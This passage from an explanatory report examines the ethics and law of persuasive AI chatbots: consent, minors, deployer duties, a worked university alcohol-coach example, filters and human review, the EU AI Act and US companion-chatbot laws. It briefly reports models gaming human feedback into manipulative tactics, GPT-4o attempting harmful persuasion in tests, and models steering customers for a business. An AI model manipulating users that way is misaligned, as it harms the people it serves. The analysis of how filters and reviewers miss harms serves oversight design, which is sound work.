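Consent also assumes that the person is able to make the decision, and this ability can come and go. A smoker might tell a coaching chatbot on Monday, "If I ask you to stop when I'm craving a cigarette, ignore me." At two o'clock on Saturday morning, they tell it to stop. The smoker was calmer on Monday and had thought more carefully about the request, but if the chatbot ignores them now, they have no way to stop it. It could reasonably remind the smoker once of Monday's request and then stop.

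Persuasion can be acceptable without valid consent, as in a suicidal crisis, where requiring consent could lead to a death. A desperate person may agree to anything, so their agreement means little, but a helpline can't wait for valid consent before trying to keep them alive. The danger, together with the good chance that the person will later be glad of the attempt, justifies it. This exception is easy to abuse, so it should apply only to grave and immediate danger, and the system should bring in a human as quickly as it can.

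If a customer tells a betting site's chatbot that they can't stop gambling, the site shouldn't treat their next click as freely given consent to hear about a new offer.

#### Minors

Children gain the ability to consent gradually. A 16-year-old may fully understand a revision coach, while a six-year-old may not grasp that a friendly cartoon character belongs to a company that wants to sell something. Researchers and doctors usually address this by asking for a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement.

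Requiring parental consent works less well when the parent is part of the problem, or when the child won't seek help if a parent has to know. A teenager who is hiding an eating disorder might not use a prevention chatbot that first asks for a parent's email address. It may be better to let older teenagers decide for themselves whether to use a well-tested health programme with human support.

A shop has a weaker case for relying on a parent's permission, because its persuasion isn't meant to help the child and permission doesn't make a child any better at resisting it. The shop often can't tell how old a customer is, so unless it checks, it should assume that some of the customers its assistant is trying to persuade are children.

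## What deployers are responsible for

A shop that can't tell whether its customers are children can still decide whether to give its assistant a persuasive goal. Decisions like this belong to the deployer, and the case for holding deployers responsible for the resulting harm has four premises:

1. The deployer chooses the goal, the topic and the audience.
2. It can foresee what kinds of people the system might harm, and how.
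3. It can reduce the harm, if necessary by switching the system off.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a foreseeable risk for their own purposes, and can reduce it at a reasonable cost, ought to do so.

If all four are true, deployers ought to reduce the harm that their persuasive systems do.

Deployers nearly always make the choices in the first premise, even if they have no technical skill. The charity decided to text past donors and ask for £5 a month, and no engineer had to agree. EU law is similar. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines on AI disclosure that an organisation can be a deployer without technical control over a system, as long as it decides what the system is for and how to use it. But a company that commissions an advertising agency and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer. A charity that hired a fundraising agency on those terms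 might not legally be a deployer, even though it chose the goal and supplied the donors' phone numbers.

A deployer can foresee harm without knowing who will suffer it. The charity can't know that Ruth is short of money this month, but it can be sure that some of its donors are. It can also switch the bot off, as NEDA did with Tessa, though this can itself cause harm if people rely on the system or the deployer has closed the service it replaced.

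The fourth premise is a moral claim, and most people already accept it in other settings. For example, a restaurant must know what is in its soup, even though it needn't know any particular diner's allergies. It is harder to decide how much effort is reasonable. Reading 50 transcripts a week is reasonable for a bot that discusses alcohol but probably excessive for one that recommends novels.

### Objections

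Deployers have duties even when providers control how a system behaves. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, points out that companies that license a chatbot may have limited visibility into its design and limited control over it. NEDA was in this position if, as it said, its supplier added a generative feature without consulting it. Such a deployer may be unable to fix the system, but it knows that it can't see inside the system, and it can demand notice of changes, find another supplier or do without. A small charity may have little bargaining power, which is a good reason to give providers duties as well, but not to release the charity from its own.

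Nobody can foresee every harm, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* allow for this. They give the example of a user who becomes depressed because of personal events the provider doesn't know about. But a deployer can prepare for unexpected harms by launching on a small scale and reading complaints. Harms can also become foreseeable over time. Once someone had complained that Tessa was recommending "healthy" snacks, NEDA had reason to expect more diet advice.

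The remaining objection is that users choose freely, and Ruth could have said no. But the bot's purpose was to change her choice, so the charity can't treat that choice as unrelated to the bot. The objection gets weaker the more the system pressures users or hides information from them. If the bot tells Ruth the truth, asks once and makes it easy to cancel, the charity has done little wrong, even if she later regrets the gift. The objection doesn't apply to her partner, who made no choice.

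### Dividing the work with the provider

The European Commission expects each organisation to take the measures it is best placed to take. Providers should build in safeguards, rule out banned uses in their contracts and explain what human oversight the system needs. Deployers should not bypass those safeguards. For a persuasive system, a sensible division would look like this:

| Task | Provider | Deployer |
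|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | Trains and tests the model not to deceive | Gives it no reason to deceive, and supplies correct facts |
| Disclosure | Builds in a notice that the system is AI | Adds the aim, the sponsor and a way out |
| Users in difficulty | Makes the system able to recognise signs of distress | Knows who is likely to use it, and arranges human help |
| Updates | Gives notice, and keeps the old version running for a while | Tests the new version before switching |
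| Records | Stores conversations securely and makes them available | Reads them |
| Emergencies | Fixes or withdraws the model | Switches the system off |

An organisation that builds its own system has the duties of both a provider and a deployer. A deployer may also become a provider without meaning to. Under the disclosure guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. A charity that retrained a model on its most successful appeals could therefore take on the provider's legal duties.

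When the work is divided, each side may assume that the other has done a task. The contract should specify who tests the system after an update, and both sides should test it for serious risks.

### An alcohol coach for students

Suppose the student health service at a Dublin university wants a chatbot to help students drink less. It licenses a motivational-interviewing coach from a software company, which rents a language model from an AI developer. The health service is the deployer. Xie and colleagues, who built a motivational-interviewing system, ask deployers to analyse the specific topic for risks of harm, but don't say how. The service could work through its duties in the following order.

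#### Goal and topic

The service should start by justifying the goal to the students who will use the coach. "Fewer complaints from the neighbours" is a goal for the university. "Get students to stop drinking" depends on a view of alcohol that many students don't share. "Help students who want to drink less to reach a target they set themselves" is easier to defend, because the coach supports a choice the student has already made. The university should admit that it would also benefit from quieter weekends, and promise that nobody involved in student discipline can read the conversations.

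The goal determines what to measure. If the software company counts how many students say they "really should cut down", it will learn how good the coach is at getting students to make promises. Comparing how many drinks they have a week with the number for students on a waiting list would be closer to measuring what the students wanted.

Encouragement to drink less helps most students but could kill a few of them, because someone who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures and die if they stop suddenly. This risk is easy to miss because drinking less seems about as safe a goal as quitting smoking.

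#### People at risk

The service therefore has to identify dependent drinkers before they start using the coach. It could use AUDIT, a ten-question screening questionnaire developed for the World Health Organization. Scores range from 0 to 40, and a score of 20 or more suggests possible dependence. The service would warn students who score that high not to stop drinking suddenly, and would give them a doctor's appointment instead of the coach. If 1,000 students sign up and 3% of them score 20 or more, the service needs 30 appointments ready before launch so that it doesn't just turn away the students who most need help.

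Some students will understate their drinking, so the coach must also check conversations for signs of dependence, such as trembling hands in the morning. If a student mentions suicide, it should stop coaching and immediately bring in a person.

#### Tests and limits

Before launch, the service's clinicians could write 60 test messages and decide what an acceptable reply to each would be. In one, a student writes, "I get through a bottle of vodka a day and I'm stopping tonight." The only acceptable reply tells him not to stop without medical help and puts him in touch with a doctor, though a skilled motivational interviewer's reflex might be to praise his determination. The service should rerun these messages whenever the model, instructions or features change, alongside the simulated users and staged trials it would use for any persuasive system.

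The service should also limit how the coach persuades. It could allow open questions, reflections of both sides of a student's feelings, and accurate information. It should rule out guilt, false deadlines and invented personal stories. It should probably also rule out mentioning the calories in beer, because a student with an eating disorder may respond by skipping dinner. If a student is obviously drunk when she writes, the coach should help her get home safely and leave her weekly target for another day.

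If the software company offers a version that infers students' moods from their voices, the service should get legal advice before accepting it. EU law bans emotion recognition in educational institutions except for medical or safety reasons.

#### After launch

A clinician should read every conversation that a student complains about or the software flags, as well as a random sample. Suppose the coach says something harmful in 1% of conversations. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains at least one of them is

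$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

After four weeks and 200 conversations, the chance rises to about 87%. With a sample this size, reviewers would find a fairly common fault within about a month but could miss a rare one for years. Students will be discussing their health, so they should know from the start that clinicians read some of the conversations.

A service that offers students a chatbot to coach them on drinking less should put in writing, before the first student signs up, when it will stop using the coach. It might switch the coach off immediately if the coach encourages a dependent drinker to stop suddenly, and pause it if students using it drink more than those on the waiting list. The nurse on duty should be able to switch it off without asking the manager who bought it. Students who were using it should then get a message naming someone to contact.

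The service's last duty is to report what went wrong to the affected student, the software company, any regulator the law requires it to tell, and other universities that use the same coach. NEDA at first dismissed the account of the woman who exposed Tessa's diet advice. A service that had already decided whom to tell would find it harder to dismiss such an account.

### Human approval and automatic filters

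Some system builders propose catching harmful messages before they reach the user. Nozue and colleagues set out three layers of protection for their fundraising agent. The first is a language model with extensive safety training, such as GPT-4o. The second is a planned filter that would reject emotional appeals or time pressure if they caused too much stress or targeted vulnerable people. The third is a human operator who approves each message before the system sends it. Nozue and colleagues consider human involvement necessary for any real-world use, especially on sensitive topics.

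A deployer can't assume that a model will refuse to attempt harmful persuasion, since GPT-4o often attempted it when researchers tested it. Newer models may do better, but the deployer would have to check.

A filter has the problem that harmful messages are probably rare. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 messages that the charity's bot writes are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of these but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It would catch 45 harmful messages and block about 498 harmless ones. The share of blocked messages that are really harmful would be

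$$\frac{45}{45 + 498} \approx 8\%$$

Staff who checked the blocked messages would find that 11 out of 12 were fine, and might soon stop looking carefully. Five harmful messages would still get through. The filter would also be less reliable for messages whose harm depends on the reader, such as "Could you manage £5?", which is harmful only if Ruth can't afford it. Training against a filter can replace one harmful tactic with another, as happened with the flight-booking assistant.

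Human approval of each message is slow and expensive. Nozue and colleagues' full system took about two seconds per turn without it. If a reviewer earning £15 an hour spends 30 seconds on each message, approval costs 12.5p a message, and reviewing 1,000 conversations of ten messages each takes about 83 hours. The delay could be dangerous for the student who writes at night about stopping drinking, unless the service has reviewers on duty then. The delay might be beneficial for the charity's bot, since speed may be part of AI's advantage over human persuaders.

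Reviewers also make mistakes, as the Reddit experiment showed. A reviewer who sees one message at a time may miss a pattern. For example, each of the bot's reflections might be accurate, but none of them might mention Ruth's worries about money. A reviewer whose job is to raise donations also has a reason to approve the bot's messages.

Having people approve every message makes most sense when there are few conversations and mistakes would be serious. In other cases, it is probably better for people to approve the opening message and the list of permitted strategies, take over when a conversation shows signs of danger, and read a sample of whole conversations afterwards.

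### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on manipulation by AI. It applies to organisations in the EU, and to those elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output, so it wouldn't cover a British charity that texts only British donors. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities took effect in February 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act* web page). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

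Article 5(1)(a) bans a manipulative system only if it meets four conditions. The Commission explains in its guidelines how it interprets each condition, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

- Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. This covers both providers and deployers.
- The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Nobody has to intend the manipulation. A system that learned manipulative tactics by gaming human feedback can qualify, but one whose manipulation is merely incidental doesn't, provided that its provider has taken suitable precautions.
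- The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone else.

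The last condition excludes most of the cases in earlier sections. Under the guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. If the charity's bot invented a supporter who would double every gift, and 100,000 donors each lost £5 because of it, the ban might not apply.

The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to push them into excessive exercise, which could foreseeably give some of them a heart attack. The ban covers this chatbot even if its provider never intended the harm. It does not cover another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking, because quitting causes only temporary discomfort and improves their health. Yet these smokers never have a chance to consider the influence or resist it. Anyone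 who thinks this is wrong in itself will find the ban too narrow, since it addresses process harm only when significant outcome harm is also likely.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment can count as economic situations. Loneliness doesn't, although exploiting it may breach the general ban on manipulation. Ruth's one tight month probably wouldn't qualify, but a donor's unmanageable debts might.

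The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion as persuasion that is open about the system's objectives, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. Influence can be legal without meeting this description, so a careful deployer should use the description rather than the ban as its standard.

The Act sets stricter duties, including human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those intended to influence how people vote. But Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that the penalties for high-risk AI are on hold.

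### Disclosure and consumer protection in the EU

Article 50 has required chatbots to tell people that they are AI since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the provider, who must design the system so that people know by their first interaction. A notice hidden in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a vague word such as "assistant". The European Commission thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough, but that riskier conversations, such as those involving health advice or users in emotional distress, will probably need reminders. The student coach should therefore repeat its notice.

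The notice only has to disclose that the system is an AI. A chatbot can comply without revealing its aim, its sponsor or what information it has about the user, although people resist persuasion more when they know the aim. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making purchases or negotiating, must also disclose whom they are acting for.

Human approval can remove the duty. The guidelines exempt messages that humans, as the main participants in the conversation, have properly reviewed and sent. It isn't enough that a human could have stepped in. If the charity's staff approved and sent every text, Ruth might never learn that an AI had written them. Human review can protect her from harmful messages, but it could also leave her knowing less about who was persuading her.

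The Act also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, though research ethics rules still apply. Researchers running a covert experiment like the one on Reddit might therefore not have to disclose their bots.

EU consumer law fills some of these gaps. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, and even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. If a budgeting app recommended a charity and hid that the charity had paid for this, the app would be much easier to challenge under this directive than under the AI Act. A separate directive requires traders to describe a service's main characteristics before a contract binds the customer,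 and the Commission says that for a virtual coaching service this may include the use of AI. But consumer law covers businesses' dealings with their customers, so it offers little protection from a political campaign.

### Companion and therapy chatbots in the United States

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or therapists. California's companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled, to have a procedure for users in crisis, and to protect minors. An operator that knows a user is a minor must recommend a break every three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

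In March 2026, Washington and Oregon passed laws similar to California's companion chatbot law (compared in Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both take effect on 1 January 2027 and go further than California's by restricting manipulative ways of keeping young users engaged. In Washington, these include imitating a romantic partner and asking a minor to spend money to keep the relationship going (IAPP, *A view from DC*). People can sue under all three laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*, 2026), so users have a remedy even when regulators are busy.

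These laws would not cover most of the systems in earlier sections. The charity's bot and the bookshop's assistant, for example, aren't companion chatbots. Washington's limits on manipulation protect only minors, so an adult whose companion begs him not to leave would have to rely on other laws, such as the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices.

Rules for therapy chatbots vary more from state to state. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to conduct therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising in their conversations. The student alcohol coach might be lawful in Utah but unlawful in Illinois if a regulator considered it therapy.

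### The AI companies' own rules

A deployer that rents a model must also follow the model developer's rules, which in some places go further than the law. Developers revise these rules often, so the charity would need to check the version in force.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, whether or not this causes significant harm. They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying, even when it is honest. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 lets business customers restrict and adjust what Claude does, but not turn it against the users it talks to. It forbids manipulating users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or threats. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 focuses on deception, such as fraud, impersonation and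 misleading claims about elections or harmful health practices.

The companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks of AI. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the list of dangerous capabilities it tracks before releasing a model, and said it would address persuasion through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list five months later. Its threshold concerns a model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm on a large scale, so a model could stay far below it and still pressure Ruth.

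A company's written policies don't reliably predict how its models will behave. Google and OpenAI both have policies against deceiving people, but three of Google's models usually followed instructions to steer customers for a business's benefit, while one of OpenAI's almost never did.

### Harmful conversations that the rules miss

The table shows how the rules apply to five conversations. The first three columns are for a user who lives in the EU, and the last is for one who lives in California, Washington or Oregon. Several answers would depend on the details.

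| Conversation | Ban on manipulation | AI notice | Consumer law | State companion laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest appeal leads Ruth to give away her electricity money | Doesn't apply, as the bot used no manipulative technique | Reveals only that the bot is AI | Probably doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| A budgeting app hides that a charity pays for its advice | Probably doesn't apply, as the loss is small | Doesn't reveal the sponsor | Probably applies | Don't apply |
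| A companion makes an adult feel guilty for leaving | Applies only if serious harm is likely | Reveals only that the companion is AI | May apply | Require a notice, but limit such tactics only for minors |
| A coach sincerely encourages a dependent drinker to stop tonight | Probably doesn't apply, despite the danger | Reveals only that the coach is AI | Probably doesn't apply | Don't apply |
| A campaign's bot misleads thousands of voters | Hard to apply, as each voter loses little | Reveals only that the bot is AI | Doesn't apply | Don't apply |

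The dependent drinker is in the greatest danger of the five, and none of these rules clearly protects him. The coach is open about what it is, is meant to help him and uses no tricks, so a ban on manipulation does not fit his case. Rules on medical devices, product safety or negligence may apply, but courts would usually consider negligence only after he had been hurt. Before then, his safety depends mostly on whether the health service asked how much he drinks.
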